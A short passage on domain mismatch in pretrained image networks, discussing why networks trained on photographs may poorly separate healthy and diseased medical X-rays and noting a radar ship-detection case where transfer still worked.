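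Specialised images may need a different base set. Heng and colleagues warn that networks trained on natural images may not suit medical ones, and suggest including images from the field in the training data. A network trained on photographs might respond to every X-ray mainly as a smooth grey picture, giving healthy and diseased lungs nearly the same statistics. A calibration model can't recover a difference missing from the network's output. A base set from another field can still work, though. GEPC detected ships in radar images using a network trained on photographs of scenes, although ships on empty water are much more visible than most signs of disease.
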